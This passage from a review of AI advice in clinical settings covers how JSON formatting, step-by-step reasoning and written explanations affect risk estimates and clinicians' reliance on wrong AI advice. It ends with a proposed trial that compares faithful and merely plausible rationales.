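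None of these experiments compared JSON with free text for estimating a patient's numeric risk. Apart from DDXPlus and the discharge summaries, the evidence comes mostly from mathematics, logic puzzles and exam questions, where one mistake in the working can make the answer wrong. A mistake in a clinical rationale might change a risk estimate only from 0.32 to 0.30. We therefore can't infer from a 4-point loss on a mathematics test whether, or by how much, AUROC would fall.

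The format could also affect calibration without changing how patients are ranked. If asking for JSON lowered every patient's log-odds by 0.4, the woman's estimated risk would fall from 0.32 to 0.24, but the AUROC would stay the same. A developer would have to run the model on the same patients several times each in free text, with JSON requested and with JSON enforced, and compare calibration as well as ranking to detect such a shift.

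## Whether the written reasoning helps the clinician who reads it

Supporters of requiring written reasoning expect it to help doctors catch errors even if it had no part in producing the risk estimate, while critics fear that it makes wrong estimates look correct. Only experiments with readers can show which effect is larger, and most so far have studied diagnoses rather than risk estimates.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

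In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One randomly assigned group worked without help. The others saw advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a plain diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

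Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain diagnosis, though the lower end of that last interval is close to zero (0.3 to 14.2).

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors, but their figures on how often radiologists followed the model's advice don't support this very well.

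| Advice | GPT-4 correct | Followed correct diagnosis, sound explanation | Followed correct diagnosis, flawed explanation | Followed wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | Followed wrong diagnosis, flawed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five (first item) | 65% | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

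Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and about 28% with a plain diagnosis. The reasoning therefore reduced this kind of error only compared with the list of diagnoses, which may have made radiologists less likely to consider diagnoses that were not on it. With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was flawed than when it was sound, which is hard to explain if they were checking the steps.

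Some of the 7.2-point advantage over the plain diagnosis probably came from reasoning improving the model's advice, as supporters of required reasoning would expect, and not from radiologists reading the reasoning. GPT-4 got one more case in 20 right when it reasoned step by step. If 90% of radiologists followed it on that case, this could add as much as 4.5 points. The advantage persisted when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It was no longer significant when they kept only the cases on which the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, although this also removed the cases where help had made more difference.

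### Who follows wrong advice

Wrong advice can mislead experts even when it comes without a rationale. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

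Training physicians to use AI does not fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in which one group received error-free ChatGPT advice on six cases and the other received advice with errors planted in three of them. The newsletter AI-Rx gives their scores as 84.9% and 73.3%. If the planted errors caused the whole gap, they lowered the score on each affected case by about 23 points on average. The trial did not compare advice with and without reasoning, so it can't show whether the reasoning made the errors more or less harmful.

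An earlier trial by Jabbour and colleagues varied the explanation, though it used images rather than text. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* reports that systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3%, and *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

In the first of two experiments in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to judge whether 12 moles were melanomas, with help from an AI that was wrong about two of them. They randomly assigned some participants to see only the AI's prediction and confidence, and others to also see a heat map, similar images or a written explanation. When the AI was right, it raised accuracy by 13.4 points with a written explanation and by 8.6 points with the prediction alone. When it was wrong, it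 lowered accuracy by 21.1 points with a written explanation and by 14.6 points with the prediction alone. The written explanation made lay people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right.

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, typing in up to three diagnoses for images of skin disease. Wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy, with or without an explanation. Xu, Hu and colleagues call the physicians resilient, but their accuracy was already too low to fall much. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and a physician who replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis scores the same. Medical students deferred to the AI more than physicians did on the same task, so experience probably gives some protection. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study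 of ten readers and 100 chest imaging cases that suggests something similar.

The lead author, quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, suggests that experts judge an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced readers can treat it as part of the evidence. More physicians appeared to defer when they saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis, particularly with written explanations. However, the study counted physicians as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong, which could easily happen without deference on such hard images.

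Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article, that clinicians' accuracy rose most with the prediction alone, by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 points with written explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Written explanations did clearly help physicians judge when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with such explanations and 0.08 without AI.

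All these explanations were post-hoc by design. An image classifier made each prediction, and a separate model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for it. When the classifier misclassified an unusual but benign mole as a melanoma, GPT-4V cited the mole's asymmetry. A lay reader could see that the mole was asymmetrical and trust the wrong prediction more.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), 28 physicians each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. They first gave their own diagnosis, then revised it after seeing a list of ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and again after seeing the model's reasoning. The suggestions improved their scores, but the reasoning brought no significant further gain. The reasoning also did not help when the correct diagnosis was missing from the list. The comparison was not randomised,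 because the physicians always saw the reasoning last, after they had responded to the list.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), too, participants overrode wrong advice about as often with an explanation (37.7% of the time) as without one (40.0%). A review, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), finds that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but doesn't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

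Whether advice looks well supported may matter more than whether it comes with an explanation. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions before and after seeing a model's answer with cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the model's answer. When their first answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These counts are small, and because the study did not randomise how convincing the sources looked, the physicians' doubts about their own answers may have affected how they judged the sources.

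### Lay trust and clinical quality

Afolabi and colleagues compared what lay people trust with what physicians consider accurate. Five physicians and ten lay people rated three models' answers to 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a public medical forum, on scales from 1 to 5. The raters did not know which model had written each answer. The last column gives the correlation between physicians' accuracy ratings and lay people's trustworthiness ratings across the 30 questions.

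| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Trustworthiness (lay people) | Correlation of accuracy and trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 3.98 | 0.03 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.24 | 3.91 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 3.83 | 0.47 |

The physicians saw clear differences between the models, but the lay people trusted all three about equally. For ChatGPT-5 and Claude, lay people's trust was almost unrelated to accuracy. For ChatGPT-5, lay people tended to find the more accurate answers harder to understand (correlation −0.37).

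Disagreement among the raters limits how high these correlations can be. The reliability of the average ratings was 0.49 for physicians and 0.50 for lay people, so even if the two groups valued exactly the same thing, the observed correlation would be only about 0.5. Gemini's correlation of 0.47 is close to that limit. But with 30 questions, the 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT-5's correlation of 0.03 runs from about −0.33 to 0.39, and the differences between models could be due to chance.

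The participants rated short answers, not separate reasoning fields. Afolabi and colleagues call the physicians' scores measures of faithfulness, but Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that human judges can rate only plausibility.

### A trial of faithful and merely plausible rationales

None of these experiments shows whether a faithful rationale helps readers more than one that is merely plausible. Spitzer and colleagues varied the format of the explanation, and Xu, Hu and colleagues varied whether there was a written explanation. Neither team compared explanations that reflected the model's process with equally convincing ones that did not. Readers who did better with an explanation might have benefited from its medical content or its clarity, whether or not it was faithful.

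A trial could separate these by showing doctors the same estimate with different rationales. Suppose the chart of the woman with pneumonia again contains the line "risk score last night: low", pasted in from another patient's notes. Repeated case edits have established that this line lowers the model's estimate from 0.32 to 0.20. The researchers prepare two rationales for the 0.20, each consistent with what the chart contains:

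- Faithful: "She is breathing on her own, and last night's risk score was low."
- Merely plausible: "She is breathing on her own, and an oxygen mask is enough for now."

A separate panel of clinicians rates how convincing each rationale is, and the researchers keep only pairs with similar ratings. The panel must not see the charts, because members who could see that the score belonged to someone else would rate the faithful rationale lower, and the matching would then discard the cases in which faithfulness could help. The doctors in the trial get the charts, so they can look up the score and discover the mistake.

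The trial would use past patients whose outcomes are known. About half of the model's estimates would be distorted by a misleading entry like this one, and the rest would be sound. The researchers would randomly assign doctors to see one of the following:

- the estimate alone
- the estimate with the faithful rationale
- the estimate with the merely plausible rationale
- the estimate with a numerical list of what each finding contributed to it
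- the estimate with the model's own unedited rationale

Each doctor would write down a risk before seeing the model's estimate and again afterwards. The weight the doctor gives to the model is then

w = (final risk − initial risk) / (model's risk − initial risk)

A doctor who starts at 0.40, sees the model's 0.20 and settles on 0.30 has moved half of the way to the model's estimate, which gives the model a weight of 0.5. The main outcome would be the average weight for sound estimates minus the average weight for distorted ones. If a rationale raises both averages from 0.5 to 0.7, it makes doctors trust the model more without helping them tell good estimates from bad. If it leaves the weight for sound estimates at 0.5 and lowers the weight for distorted ones to 0.2, it helps them catch errors. The weight is undefined when the doctor and the model initially agree, so the researchers should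 also compare the Brier scores of all the final estimates, along with treatment decisions and the time taken.

If weights have a standard deviation of 0.4, the trial would need about 250 readings of distorted estimates per group to detect a difference of 0.1 between two groups, and more if each doctor contributes several readings. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, the step-by-step group read wrong diagnoses only 92 times.

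Such a trial can test only whether naming the true influences on the risk estimate helps doctors. It cannot test whether it matters that the text helped produce the estimate, because a doctor who reads the same words beside the same number will react the same way either way.

Supporters of required reasoning would predict that the model's own rationale helps doctors catch distorted estimates, because it gives them claims to check. Critics would predict that it has much the same effect as the merely plausible one, and that doctors accept distorted estimates more often with either rationale than with the number alone. Those who want software to calculate the risk would expect the list of contributions to work best, because it would show that last night's score lowered the log-odds by 0.63, whereas the faithful sentence does not show how much the score mattered.

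Doctors might also do equally well with the faithful rationale and the merely plausible one. Faithfulness would then matter little to a doctor reading about one patient, but a developer looking for the cause of repeated errors could still need it.
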